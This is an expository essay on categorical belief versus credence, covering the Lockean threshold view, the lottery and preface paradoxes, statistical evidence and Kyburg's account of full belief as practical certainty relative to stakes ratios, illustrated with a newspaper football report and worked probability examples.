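# Categorical belief and high credence: holding a conclusion as settled while staying open to new evidence

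## How does treating something as settled differ from being very confident of it?

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, describe a person's opinions in two ways. They say either that the person believes a claim, disbelieves it or suspends judgement on it, or how confident the person is of it, usually with a number from 0 to 1. The all-or-nothing attitude is *categorical belief* (also called "outright" or "full" belief), and the number is a *credence*. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, works mostly with credences, while the formal theory of belief revision, which studies how opinions should change as information comes in, works mostly with categorical beliefs. Most people seem to have both attitudes towards many claims, and epistemologists disagree about how the two are related.

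Suppose you read in one good newspaper, the *Times*, that Arsenal beat Chelsea last night. The case comes from the philosopher John Hawthorne, and Salow (2024) discusses it in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*. You now take it that Arsenal won. You tell a friend so, and you add three points to Arsenal's total in the league table without keeping a second table in case the paper got the score wrong. If pressed, you would concede that newspapers sometimes print wrong scores. And if you read in the *Guardian* that the match was a draw, you would stop taking it that Arsenal won.

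Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, describes a lottery player called Lottie. She knows that the lottery is fair and has 10,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. She bets accordingly, so her credence that her own ticket will lose is 0.9999. But she is cautious and forms no belief either way about whether it will lose, and it then wins.

Williamson holds that Lottie was not mistaken about anything. She believed that her ticket's chance of losing was 0.9999, and she was right about that. If she had also believed that the ticket would lose, she would have been wrong, because it won. She was not wrong, so her high credence cannot have amounted to that belief. Her credence did turn out to be far from the truth, but that can happen without the person having made an error. In the newspaper case, by contrast, if the *Times* misprinted the score and the match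 ended in a draw, you were wrong about the match, however sensible it was to trust the paper.

Someone who thinks belief is just high confidence will object that the story begs the question by stipulating that Lottie forms no belief. But high confidence without belief is easy to recognise outside lotteries. Williamson's other example is a juror who raises her probability of guilt as strong evidence comes in, but holds off believing the accused is guilty because she wants to keep an open mind until the closing arguments are over.

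The English word "believe" obscures this difference. Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre have argued that in ordinary talk it expresses something weak. If someone asks you in August which team you believe will win the league, you may name the most likely one even though you give it less than an even chance. Williamson accepts that people often use the word this way, but he thinks that in other settings it expresses the stronger state, which Lottie lacks and which English can also express with "fully believe" and "be sure".

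### Propositions, credences and odds

People believe, or have credences in, *propositions*, which are claims that are true or false, such as that Arsenal won. Formal work usually represents a proposition as the set of possibilities in which it is true. How finely to divide the possibilities depends on what is at issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains that someone who wonders who will be the next mayor of Vienna doesn't need to distinguish possibilities that differ only in whether the mayor is left-handed. Similarly, three possibilities (win, draw, loss) are enough if you care only about the result of the match, but you need the scorelines if you care about goal difference. "Arsenal won" is then the set that contains 1–0, 2–0, 2–1 and so on.

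A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, modelled as a probability. If a set of possibilities covers every case and no two can both be true, the credences in them must add up to 1. The credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it up. Philosophers have traditionally measured credences by the bets a person is willing to take, though this measure is rough. A credence of p can also be expressed as *odds* of p to 1 − p, the ratio of the credence in a proposition to the credence in its negation. A credence of 0.75 gives odds of 3 to 1, and Lottie's 0.9999 gives odds of 9,999 to 1.

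Credences should change when evidence arrives, and the standard rule for changing them is *conditionalization*. The new credence in a proposition A, after learning evidence E and nothing more, should equal the old credence in A conditional on E:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{new}}(A) = \Pr(A \mid E) = \frac{\Pr(A \cap E)}{\Pr(E)}$$

Here A ∩ E is the set of possibilities in which both A and E are true. The formula works only if the old credence in E was above 0, since otherwise it divides by zero.

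The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* turns the rule into a procedure that one could carry out by hand. Set the credence in every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then multiply the credences that remain by a common factor so that they again add up to 1. To try this on the match, suppose that before opening the paper you gave Arsenal an even chance of having won. Suppose also that the *Times* reports a win in 99 cases out of 100 when there was one, and in 1 case out of 100 when there was not. (The figures are invented, and probably unkind to the *Times*.)

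| Possibility | Before reading | After zeroing | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenal won, paper reports a win | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| Arsenal won, paper reports something else | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Arsenal did not win, paper reports a win | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Arsenal did not win, paper reports something else | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Your credence that Arsenal won has risen from 0.5 (even odds) to 0.99 (99 to 1). Rescaling doesn't change the ratios between the remaining possibilities, so the first row is 99 times as likely as the third, just as it was before you read the report.

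On these figures, Lottie is much more confident that her ticket will lose than you are that Arsenal won, yet only you treat your question as settled. So the difference between the two attitudes cannot just be that the person with the settled belief is more confident.

### Believing and accepting

According to Williamson, the difference lies in what a person is prepared to use as a premise. To believe something outright is, roughly, to be disposed to rely on it when working out what to do. You reason from "Arsenal won", so you can conclude that Arsenal have three more points. Lottie reasons from "my ticket has a 0.9999 chance of losing". She can't conclude from this that she may throw the ticket away, because it leaves open that the ticket will win.

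A person can also take two things to be true, and so believe both categorically, while being more confident of one than the other. In *The relationship between belief and credence*, Jackson gives the example of believing both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that it will be sunny tomorrow, with a credence of about 0.9999 in the first and about 0.9 in the second.

Jackson reports a standing challenge to explain why people have beliefs as well as credences, which carry more information. If a person's beliefs recommend the same actions as her credences, the beliefs are redundant, and if they recommend different actions, she should follow her credences. One reply is that people have limited mental capacity, and belief lets them ignore small possibilities of error and get on with their reasoning.

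An example adapted from Williamson shows how much settled belief can simplify reasoning. Suppose you believe that your lost keys are either in the car or in the kitchen. You look in the car and come to believe that they are not there. You can then conclude in one step that they are in the kitchen, and you can use that conclusion just as you used the premises. Suppose instead that you have only credences, 0.8 that the keys are in the car or the kitchen and 0.8 that they are not in the car. Your credence that they are in the kitchen could then be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. To settle on a value, you would need a further credence about how the possibilities overlap, and another for each further step. This is a good reason for creatures like us to have settled beliefs. It is less clearly a reason for a thinker with unlimited memory, who could keep track of every combination.

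People also reason from things they do not believe. In Williamson's example, engineers calculate with Newton's mechanics although they know that it is strictly false, because it is simple and close enough for their purposes. This is *acceptance*, which means taking a proposition as given in a particular context, whether or not one believes it in every context. The *context* is the setting in which someone reasons, including the question, the options, the stakes and the possibilities they take seriously. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another where it is just as relevant. He distinguishes acceptance from belief, and also from merely supposing or pretending that a claim is true. The engineers illustrate one way in which acceptance can differ from belief.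 They rely on Newton's mechanics because they believe it is a good enough approximation, whereas you rely on Arsenal's win because you think it happened.

### How a belief can lose its support

A reasonable belief can later stop being reasonable. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of spooning from a bowl labeled "sugar" into your coffee, then tasting the coffee and finding that the bowl held salt. Epistemologists call such a loss of justification *defeat* and whatever causes it a *defeater*.

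The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* illustrates the two main kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a belief false. Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field and believes that there is one, but the field's owner then tells her that he has no sheep there. An *undercutting* defeater takes away the reason for a belief without giving a reason to think it false. A visitor to a factory sees red-looking widgets and believes that they are red, but the superintendent then explains that red lamps are shining on them to show up hairline cracks. The widgets may still be red, since red widgets would look red under those lamps too, but their appearance is no longer a reason to think so.

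The *Guardian*'s report of a draw would rebut your belief that Arsenal won. If you learned instead that your copy of the *Times* was a spoof, printed before kick-off by someone who chose the results by tossing a coin, that would undercut the belief. On the invented figures above, your credence would return to 0.5, where it stood before you read anything. An undercutting defeater cannot by itself lower your credence further, but strong enough rebutting evidence can, and may even lead you to believe that Arsenal did not win.

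A defeater can be mistaken and still remove a belief's justification. Even if Arsenal did win and the *Guardian* made the mistake, your belief lost its justification when you read the second report. Some philosophers also use the word for facts that a person has never come across, such as the fact that an unread *Guardian* on the next table reports a different result. They think such facts can prevent a true belief from being knowledge. When someone changes their mind for good reason, the defeaters involved are ones they have come across.

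### Fallibilism

*Fallibilism* is the view that a person can know something, or fully believe it, even though it has some chance of being false. On this view, you may know from a single report that Arsenal won, although such reports can be wrong. Salow describes fallibilists as holding that almost everything we know has some chance of being false. The view is attractive because newspapers, memory and eyesight can all be wrong, so people would know very little if knowledge required ruling out every chance of error.

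But the view is awkward to put into words. "Arsenal won, but they might not have" sounds like someone taking back what they have just said. Salow suggests that fallibilists can take "might" to mean that the chance is large enough to make the belief unreasonable, which a chance of 0.01 need not be. This seems a fair account of how people talk, though it does not explain why anyone is entitled to disregard the 0.01.

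Fallibilism concerns the chance of error that a belief carries now, which is separate from whether the belief is *corrigible*, or open to being given up later for good reason. A person might admit a chance of error and still be too stubborn to change her mind. Perhaps someone could also see no chance of error today and yet be ready to change her mind tomorrow.

### The problem

With your newspaper in your hand, you seem to reason as if the question of who won were closed while staying ready to reopen it. It is hard to say what attitude would let you do both.

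If treating a claim as settled only means finding it probable, then nothing seems to be settled. Your 0.99 credence that Arsenal won leaves a 0.01 chance that they did not, and on this account you aren't entitled to ignore that chance when reasoning about the league table. Counting a claim as settled once its probability passes some high threshold doesn't obviously help either. Lottie's 0.9999 credence that her ticket will lose would pass almost any threshold, and treating every ticket like hers as a sure loser leads to the lottery paradox, in which a person believes of each ticket that it will lose while knowing that one will win.

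Suppose instead that it means being certain, with a credence of 1. That leaves no remainder to worry about, but it raises other problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three objections from the philosopher Jonathan Roorda. You may fully believe that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth President of the United States and still be less confident of it than you are that he either was or was not. You may also sensibly refuse to risk a million dollars on it to win one dollar. And if your credences change by conditionalization, a credence of 1 can never come down. If you are certain that Arsenal won, you give every possibility in which they did not win a credence of 0, and rescaling multiplies each credence by some factor, so those credences stay at 0. As long as you had given the *Guardian* some chance of reporting a draw, reading that report would leave you just as certain that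 Arsenal won, and so would hearing the same from everyone who had been at the ground.

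## Is a settled belief just a credence above some threshold?

The simplest answer is that to treat something as settled is to be confident enough of it. Philosophers call this the *threshold view*, or the Lockean thesis, after some remarks in John Locke's *Essay*. On this view there is a fixed number t, above 0.5 and below 1, such that:

$$\text{it is rational to believe } A \iff \text{the rational credence in } A \text{ is at least } t$$

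The Lockean thesis combines two claims, that rational belief requires high credence and that high credence is enough for rational belief. Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, treats them separately because they face different puzzles. Richard Foley, who named the thesis, derived it from the stronger claim that believing something just is being sufficiently confident of it, but one can accept the thesis without accepting that claim.

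If t were 0.5 or lower, you could believe both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails. Beyond that, there is little agreement about where t lies. Suppose t is 0.99, and your credence in Arsenal's win just reaches it after you read the *Times*.

The threshold view is attractive partly because it is simple. We already have a well-developed theory of how credences should respond to evidence, and if the threshold view is right, that theory also determines what to believe. The view also fits much of what people say. Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, notes that it sounds odd to say that the dog is probably outside but that you don't think she is.

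Any particular threshold can look arbitrary, but Dorst derives one from how much a person cares about being right and about not being wrong. (Easwaran had proved the same result earlier.) Suppose that a true belief is worth T, that a false belief costs L, and that having no belief is worth nothing. If your credence in A is c, the expected value of believing A is cT − (1 − c)L. This is above zero when

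$$c > \frac{L}{T+L}$$

Someone who thinks a false belief is twice as bad as a true one is good has a threshold of 2/3, and someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad has a threshold of 0.99. It seems reasonable for the threshold to depend on how bad error is, though each person has to judge that for themselves.

### The lottery and the preface

In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, your credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999. On the threshold view, with the threshold at 0.99, you should therefore believe that ticket 1 will lose, and you should believe the same of every other ticket.

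According to a plausible rule called *closure under conjunction*, if it is rational to believe each of several claims, it is rational to believe their *conjunction*, the claim that they are all true. Your credence that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose is 0.998, and it falls by 0.001 with each ticket you add, to 0.99 for the first ten, 0.989 for the first eleven and 0 for all 1,000, because one must win. Yet by the rule, it is rational to believe that every ticket will lose. You also know that one will win, so you end up believing a contradiction. This is the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg introduced in 1961.

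Raising the threshold doesn't solve the paradox, because a larger lottery recreates it. In *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, Buchak explains that a threshold of t requires a lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets, which is more than 100 for a threshold of 0.99 and more than 10,000 for 0.9999. Only a threshold of 1 avoids the paradox, and that brings back the problems with certainty. Another proposal is that high credence is enough for belief unless some special condition holds. Buchak reports a proof by Douven and Williamson that if this condition is purely formal, a modified lottery brings the paradox back.

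Many people would say that you shouldn't believe that your ticket will lose, only that it very probably will. Lottie took this line, and it amounts to denying that a high credence is enough for belief. It is much harder to take in the preface paradox, which comes from the logician David Makinson. Suppose a historian writes a book containing 300 claims. She has checked each one and has a credence of 0.99 in it, and the claims are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another no more likely. Surely she may believe what she has written. But her credence that all the claims are true should be

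$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

The conjunction of two claims has a probability of 0.9801, which is below the threshold, and by the 69th claim the book is more likely than not to contain a mistake. If the historian may believe each claim, and rational belief is closed under conjunction, then she may believe that her book is free of error while being 95 percent confident that it isn't. So if we accept both assumptions, we must give up the idea that rational belief requires a high credence.

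With 300 claims, she is not yet confident enough to believe that the book contains a mistake. Her credence that it contains at least one first passes 0.99 at 459 claims. She then believes every claim in the book and also believes that some claim in it is false, as authors often admit in their prefaces.

### Giving up the conjunction rule

Foley and others keep the threshold and drop the rule. They can point out that small risks add up. In Silva's example, twelve independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, but their conjunction has a probability of about 0.28. It seems strange to insist that someone may believe the conjunction when she can see that it is much more likely false than true.

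Dorst's derivation supports the same conclusion. It treats believing a proposition as a bet that gains T if the proposition is true and loses L if it is false, and whether to bet on a conjunction is a separate decision from whether to bet on its parts. Earlier philosophers, including Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher, also asked what to believe given the value of being right, but they required from the start that beliefs be closed under logic. According to Dorst, only this requirement kept them from reaching the threshold view.

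Beliefs defined by a threshold still obey much of ordinary logic. Whatever follows from a single belief is at least as probable as that belief, so if you believe that Arsenal won, you will also believe that they did not lose. You will never believe both a claim and its negation. At a threshold of 0.99, any 99 of your beliefs are consistent with one another. Each has at most a 0.01 chance of being false, so the chance that any of them is false is at most 0.99, which leaves some chance that they are all true. A contradiction needs at least 100 beliefs, and people seldom reason from so many at once.

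But the problem for ordinary reasoning starts much sooner. Suppose that the *Times* also reports that Tottenham lost, that your credence in this is 0.99 too, and that the two reports are independent. You may believe that Arsenal won and that Tottenham lost. But your credence that both happened is 0.9801, which is below the threshold, so you may not believe that Arsenal have gained three points on Tottenham. Before you use a conclusion that rests on two beliefs, you have to work out your credence in it. Settled beliefs were supposed to spare people this work, as they did in the search for the lost keys.

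*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) calls giving up closed and consistent beliefs a "substantial cost" of the threshold view. This should seriously concern anyone who thinks people reason from their beliefs, though it may not bother Foley much, since he regards talk of belief as "a simple way of categorizing our degree of confidence".

### When threshold beliefs are closed

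Perhaps we can keep both the threshold and the rule if credences have the right pattern. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, work out exactly which pattern is needed, assuming finitely many possibilities, each with a credence above 0. They call a set of beliefs *deductively closed* if it contains everything that follows logically from its members.

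Their condition requires a strongest belief, from which all the others follow, and requires each possibility it leaves open to be more probable than all the possibilities it excludes combined. Suppose instead that it leaves open a possibility that is no more probable than the excluded ones combined. Then the claim that this possibility does *not* obtain is at least as probable as the strongest belief, so it also passes the threshold. But this claim doesn't follow from the supposedly strongest belief, so that belief isn't the strongest.

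One of their examples has four possibilities with credences of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. Let these be your credences, before you see a paper, that Arsenal won, that they drew, that they lost and that fog stopped the match. What you believe then depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | What you believe | Closed? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5, up to 0.6 | Arsenal won, and whatever follows from that | Yes |
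| Above 0.6, up to 0.7 | Arsenal won or drew; they did not draw; but not that they won | No |
| Above 0.7, up to 0.9 | Arsenal won or drew, and whatever follows from that | Yes |
| Above 0.9, up to 0.95 | Arsenal did not lose; fog did not stop the match; but not both together | No |
| Above 0.95 | Only that one of the four things happened | Yes, trivially |

Raising the threshold here destroys closure, restores it and then destroys it again, even though a higher threshold seems more careful. Someone who wants closed beliefs therefore has to choose a threshold that suits her credences, and can't fix it once and for all.

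For some credences, no threshold is useful. Flaminio and colleagues prove that a threshold below 1 can give closed and non-trivial beliefs only if there is a *step*, meaning a possibility that is more probable than all the less probable ones combined. The match has two steps, since 0.6 is more than 0.4 and 0.3 is more than 0.1. The lottery has none, because every ticket is equally likely to win. You can have closed beliefs about it only if your threshold is above 0.999, and then you believe only that some ticket will win.

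The historian's 300 claims do contain a step, but it is no use to her. Given her credences, the condition would let her rule out only the possibility that all 300 claims are false, and her threshold would have to be within 10⁻⁵⁹⁸ of 1. So the result identifies credences that cause no trouble, but they don't include the credences in the two paradoxes.

Closure also becomes harder to keep as a person distinguishes more possibilities. If the strongest belief leaves n possibilities open, Flaminio and colleagues show that its probability must be above n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two possibilities and 0.99 for ninety-nine. Suppose you consider only whether Arsenal won, with a credence of 0.99 that they did. Your beliefs are closed at a threshold of 0.99. Then you remember that you hold a ticket in the 1,000-ticket lottery. You believe that Arsenal won and that your ticket will lose, but your credence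 in the conjunction is about 0.989, so your beliefs are no longer closed, even though the lottery has nothing to do with football. Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory is a more demanding attempt to keep both high probability and logic. It requires the strongest belief to stay probable whatever compatible evidence arrives.

### Statistical evidence

Some objections don't rely on the conjunction rule, so dropping the rule doesn't answer them. Buchak discusses two cases. In the first, which is well known to legal scholars, a bus hits a woman's car, and she can prove that the bus was blue and that the Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the blue buses in the city. In the second, the bus is green, and two companies each run half of the green buses. An eyewitness who is wrong a quarter of the time identifies the bus as one of the Green Bus Company's.

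The reasonable credence is 0.8 that the Blue Bus Company's bus was responsible in one case, and 0.75 that the Green Bus Company's was responsible in the other. Yet it seems reasonable to believe only the claim about the Green Bus Company. No threshold can produce this result, because any threshold low enough to include the less probable claim also includes the more probable one. If 0.75 seems too low for belief, you can raise both numbers and keep their order. A threshold that varies with the stakes would not help, because the stakes are the same in both cases.

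A person can stop believing something while becoming more confident of it. Buchak imagines Kelly, a game show contestant who thinks that another contestant who hates her will choose the winner. Her credence that she won't win is 0.95, and she believes that she won't. Then she learns that a fair lottery with 100 tickets will decide the winner instead. Her credence rises to 0.99, but she now believes only that she almost certainly won't win.

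A defender might look for the difference elsewhere in the person's credences, such as in how fragile they are, but Buchak finds that the credence resting on bare statistics is no more fragile than the other. She adds to each bus case a new, independent eyewitness, right three times in four, who names the other company. The credence about the Blue Bus Company falls from 0.8 to about 0.57, and the one about the Green Bus Company falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

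Buchak suspects that the difference between belief and high credence has to do with causes. Suppose someone steals your phone while only Jake and Barbara are in the room, and you know that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake took it should be about 0.91, but you wouldn't be justified in believing that he did. A guilty look would be better grounds for belief, even if it left you slightly less confident, because Jake wouldn't look guilty if he hadn't taken the phone, whereas he would be a man either way. Credences reflect how strongly two things are correlated, but generally not whether one caused the other.

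These judgements can be disputed. The eyewitness's error rate is a statistic too, so we need to explain why her report supports belief when the share of buses does not. People may also be reluctant to believe that Jake is the thief partly because suspecting him on the basis of his sex is unfair, though that doesn't apply to Kelly's case. Buchak claims only that bare statistics *sometimes* fail to justify belief, but one such case is enough to refute the rule, because the rule allows no exceptions.

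Dorst replies that people form beliefs on statistical evidence all the time. When you hear there is a 70 percent chance of rain, you say "I think it will". A professor who knows only that 90 percent of students get good grades tells one of them, "I think you'll find it manageable". Dorst is happy to say of a woman with a lottery ticket, "I think her ticket will lose".

This is good evidence about the word "think", which, like "believe", often expresses a weak attitude. But even this weak attitude has no fixed threshold. In another of Dorst's examples, Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 520 other people hold one each. If someone asked you who will win, you might well say that you think Steve will, even though your credence is only 0.48. If one other person held all 520 remaining tickets, you would name that person instead. Dorst concludes that the threshold depends on the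 proposition and on the question being asked.

Dorst also grants that there may be an important attitude that rules out the alternatives and that people rely on in reasoning, but denies that it is belief. Whether or not we call it belief, it is the attitude you have towards Arsenal's win when you update the league table, and Dorst's defence does not explain it as a high credence.

### Being wrong

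If you believe something and it is false, you were wrong about it. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath use this platitude to argue against the threshold view, and Ross and Schroeder (2011) quote and extend their argument in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*. Suppose the threshold is 0.98, and you have a credence of 0.99 in a claim that turns out to be false. Someone tells you that you were wrong. You could fairly answer that you took no stand on whether the claim was true, and only gave it a high probability while giving its negation some probability too. But you can't give this answer if the threshold view is right, because on that view your credence of 0.99 means you believed the claim.

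Ross and Schroeder think the argument applies more widely than Fantl and McGrath intended. It still applies if the threshold rises when an error would have serious consequences, as the threshold does on one natural reading of Fantl and McGrath's own theory. A person with any credence below 1 gives the other possibility some weight, and so could make the same defence.

A defender of the threshold view can say that the defence is lame. If you ask whether Bob is in his office and I say I'm confident that he is, I seem to have told you what I think, and I would sound evasive if I later insisted that I had taken no stand. This reply has some force, but it works less well for lotteries. Someone who follows the threshold view believes of each of the 1,000 tickets that it will lose. After the draw, she must therefore say that she was wrong about the winning ticket, even though she expected one ticket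 to win and had no idea which it would be. As with Lottie, it is hard to find any mistake she made.

Ross and Schroeder explain the mistake by how a believer reasons. Like Williamson, they tie belief to a disposition to rely on a claim in reasoning. If the *Times* got the score wrong, you can't defend yourself by saying that you only thought an Arsenal win very likely, because you relied on Arsenal having won. Ross and Schroeder also argue that no credence guarantees this disposition. They imagine Quirin, who treats claims as true when his credence in them is between 0.99 and 0.999999, but only as extremely probable when his credence is higher and still short of certainty. Quirin is odd, but he seems possible, and he relies on some claims even though he is more confident of others that he doesn't rely on.

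## What does it mean to decline to bet against a conclusion?

If believing a claim means relying on it, we need to know how much reliance belief requires, because people rely on the same claim for some purposes and not others. You would update a league table based on the *Times* report, but you probably wouldn't stake your house on it. In *Full Belief*, Henry Kyburg proposes roughly that you rely on a conclusion enough to treat it as settled if you will not meet any bet against it that is worth taking.

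Like Fantl and McGrath, Kyburg holds that a person can turn out to have been wrong about a claim if she accepted it, but not if she merely found it probable. This is partly why he wants a notion of full belief.

### Acting as if a claim were true

Since bets can measure credences, perhaps they can measure full belief too. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in a claim will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the claim is true. By the same measure, a full believer, with a credence of 1, would pay a whole dollar for it. But Kyburg thinks the natural response is "Why take the chance?", since she could gain nothing by buying the ticket and might lose her dollar if the claim could possibly be false.

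Another approach ties belief to conduct in general. Engel (2005), in *Belief as a Disposition to Act*, traces it to the nineteenth-century psychologist Alexander Bain, who defined belief as what a person is prepared to act on. In 1932 the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite wrote that to believe a claim is to be disposed to act as if it were true. In the version that Kyburg discusses, a full believer acts as if the claim were true whenever its truth matters.

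In *The Dispositional Analysis*, one of the Gifford Lectures, H. H. Price points out that how people act on a belief depends on their other beliefs. A man who firmly believes that toadstools are poisonous may eat one at breakfast because he takes it for a mushroom. Drawing on Frank Ramsey, Price therefore says that a believed claim is one of the premises a person can use in practical reasoning. This is close to Williamson's account.

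Isaac Levi and Sidney Morgenbesser found a different problem in 1964. A gamble can be set up on any *contingent* claim, meaning one that could have been false. Someone who bets on the claim wins a trifle if it is true and dies if it is false. Someone who bets against it wins or loses something minor. No sane person would bet on the claim, however good the evidence. Suppose your credence in it is 0.999999, the trifle is one dollar and you value your life at ten million dollars. Betting on the claim would then cost you about nine dollars on average. So if full belief required acting as if a claim were true in all circumstances, nobody would fully believe that Arsenal won, or even that Vienna is in Austria.

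### Risk and gain

Levi and Morgenbesser describe a man who acts as if a vaccine is non-toxic when he vaccinates monkeys, but not when he vaccinates children. This might suggest that belief depends on how much a person could lose. Kyburg thinks the example is misleading, because we bring to it what we know about diseases and vaccines. He imagines instead an antibiotic for a disease that nearly always kills children but rarely kills pigs. The probability that the drug is non-toxic is 0.8 for both. We would give it to the sick children and not to the sick pigs, even though much more is at stake with the children.

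The decision depends on the *stakes ratio*, which is what you would lose by relying on a claim if it is false, divided by what you would gain if it is true. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 in 100 children and 95 in 100 pigs recover untreated, and that the drug cures every patient if it is safe and kills every patient if it is not. Relying on its safety raises a child's chance of survival by 95 percentage points if it is safe and lowers it by 5 if it is not, so the stakes ratio is 1 to 19. For a pig it is 19 to 1. A probability of 0.8 that the drug is safe gives odds of 4 to 1. The odds must exceed the stakes ratio, so they are high enough for the children but not for the pigs.

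Kyburg therefore defines full belief relative to a stakes ratio, r/s. A person fully believes a statement S relative to r/s if and only if she acts as if S were true whenever the ratio of what she risks to what she could gain is below r/s. He measures losses and gains by how much she values the outcomes, which already takes account of any dislike of gambling. Acting as if S were true rules out some actions, such as betting against S, and requires others.

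Someone who fully believes a claim relative to 99/1 also fully believes it relative to 10/1, since every choice in the narrower range also falls in the wider one. Relative to a ratio below 1, such as 1/4, you would fully believe both that a coin will land heads and that it will not. Kyburg excludes these cases by requiring the ratio to be above 1.

### Why 0.99 can be as good as certainty

Suppose that you will not meet any bet more lopsided than 99 to 1. The most tempting bet against S would then win you 99 units if S is false and cost you 1 unit if S is true. If S has probability p, the expected value of this bet is

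$$99(1-p) - p = 99 - 100p$$

The expected value of betting against S is above zero only when p is below 0.99. At any higher probability, neither this bet nor a less generous one is worth taking. The same arithmetic applies to relying on S. At worst, this would lose 99 units if S is false and gain 1 unit if it is true, so the expected value would be 100p − 99, which is above zero whenever p is above 0.99. Kyburg concludes that such a probability is "no different than certainty as far as my behavior and decisions go".

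In general, if the widest stakes ratio in view is r/s, a claim is as good as certain once its probability passes

$$\frac{r}{r+s}$$

Dorst's threshold for belief, L/(T + L), has the same form. But his L measures how much a person minds having a false belief, and his T how much she values having a true one, whereas r and s are what she would lose and gain by acting on the claim.

In *Knowledge and Uncertainty* (2013), a paper from the 1980s that appeared online much later, Kyburg calls this level *practical certainty*. It separates the claims that we are willing to bet against from those that we take for granted. His example is a bet between Sam and Sally, who have 100 dollars each and no change. A probability above 0.99 or below 0.01 is of no use to them, because they can't make a bet lopsided enough for it to matter. (Strictly, they could bet 100 dollars against 1, but 99 to 1 gives rounder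 numbers.)

Kyburg also gives the example of his car. He fully believes relative to 99/1, but not relative to any higher ratio, that it will start this afternoon. Suppose an action will cost him 50 dollars if the car doesn't start and bring him 1 dollar if it does. The ratio is 50 to 1, so he goes ahead. If the possible cost rises to 200 dollars, the ratio is outside his range and he has to consider how probable it is that the car will start. The action is worth taking if p − 200(1 − p) is above zero, which means that

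$$p > \frac{200}{201} \approx 0.995$$

If the probability that the car will start is 0.992, the first action gains him about 59 cents on average and the second loses him about 61 cents. He is equally confident that it will start in both cases, but he can take this for granted only in the first.

This may also explain why, in experiments on choices between gambles that Kyburg cites, people seem to assume that very probable events will happen and that very improbable ones will not. The habit may do them little harm if they seldom face very lopsided stakes, though one could call it irrational.

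### Combining what you accept

Fully believing each of two claims relative to certain odds does not require fully believing both together relative to the same odds. Kyburg considers the next roll of a die. The probability that it will not be a one is 5/6, or odds of 5 to 1, and the probability that it will not be a two is the same. You should fully believe each of these claims relative to 5/1. But the probability that the roll will be neither a one nor a two is 4/6, or odds of 2 to 1, so you should fully believe the two together only relative to 2/1.

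So Kyburg, like Foley, gives up closure under conjunction, but he also works out how far you can still reason from accepted claims taken together. In *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013), a conference paper from 1997, he proves that if each of k claims has a probability of at least 1 − ε, their conjunction has a probability of at least 1 − kε, whether or not the claims are independent. If you can rely on each of two claims at 99 to 1, you can therefore rely on a conclusion drawn from both at 49 to 1. That is more than enough for most talk about Arsenal gaining three points on Tottenham. A league table that depends on a weekend's ten results, each reliable at 99 to 1, may be reliable only at 9 to 1.

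So you can often reason from several beliefs without calculating a new credence at each step, as long as you count your premises and the stakes are modest. This partly answers the complaint that threshold beliefs are useless for reasoning, but you still have to count your premises, which the person looking for her keys didn't have to do.

Kyburg accepts that a person's full beliefs will sometimes be jointly inconsistent, as the historian's beliefs about her book are. For each of her measurements, a scientist can be sure that it is accurate to within three standard deviations, and she can be equally sure that a large enough set of them contains at least one that is not. (For normally distributed errors, this takes about 2,200 measurements.) She has no reason to reject any particular measurement.

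### Two bodies of accepted claims

A claim is probable only relative to some evidence, so the account must also specify the evidence. That evidence can't be the set of claims the person already accepts, because every claim in the set would have a probability of 1 relative to the set. New evidence could never lower that probability, just as it can never lower a credence of 1.

Kyburg avoids it by using two sets. The *evidential corpus* contains what a person takes as evidence. The *practical corpus* contains the claims that are probable enough relative to that evidence, and she bases her decisions on these. In the newspaper case, your evidential corpus might include the claims that you are holding today's *Times* and that it reports an Arsenal win. The claim that Arsenal won would be in your practical corpus.

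With two sets, you can stop accepting something. In an example from Kyburg's earlier paper, if your evidence about Tweety is only that she is a bird, your practical corpus includes the claim that she can fly, because practically all birds can. If you then add the fact that she is an ostrich to your evidence, your practical corpus instead includes the claim that she cannot fly.

The claims in the evidential corpus are not certain either. You could have misread the score, and a ruler can give a wrong length. Kyburg requires only that such claims have a low enough chance of error. If someone questions one, you can temporarily treat it as a candidate for practical certainty and judge it by evidence that is less open to doubt.

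Evidence should meet a higher standard than the conclusions that rest on it, and Kyburg suggests that the practical level should be the square of the evidential level. Suppose A and B are both in the evidential corpus. Once A counts as evidence, "B" and "A and B" are equally probable, because they could differ only if A were false. So if B is practically certain, "A and B" is too. But if A and B are independent and each only just reached the evidential level e, the probability that both are true is e². For the conjunction to count as practically certain, the practical level should be no higher than e².

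| Widest stakes ratio in view | Practical level | Evidential level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.866 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.909 | 0.953 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 9,999 to 1 | 0.9999 | 0.99995 |

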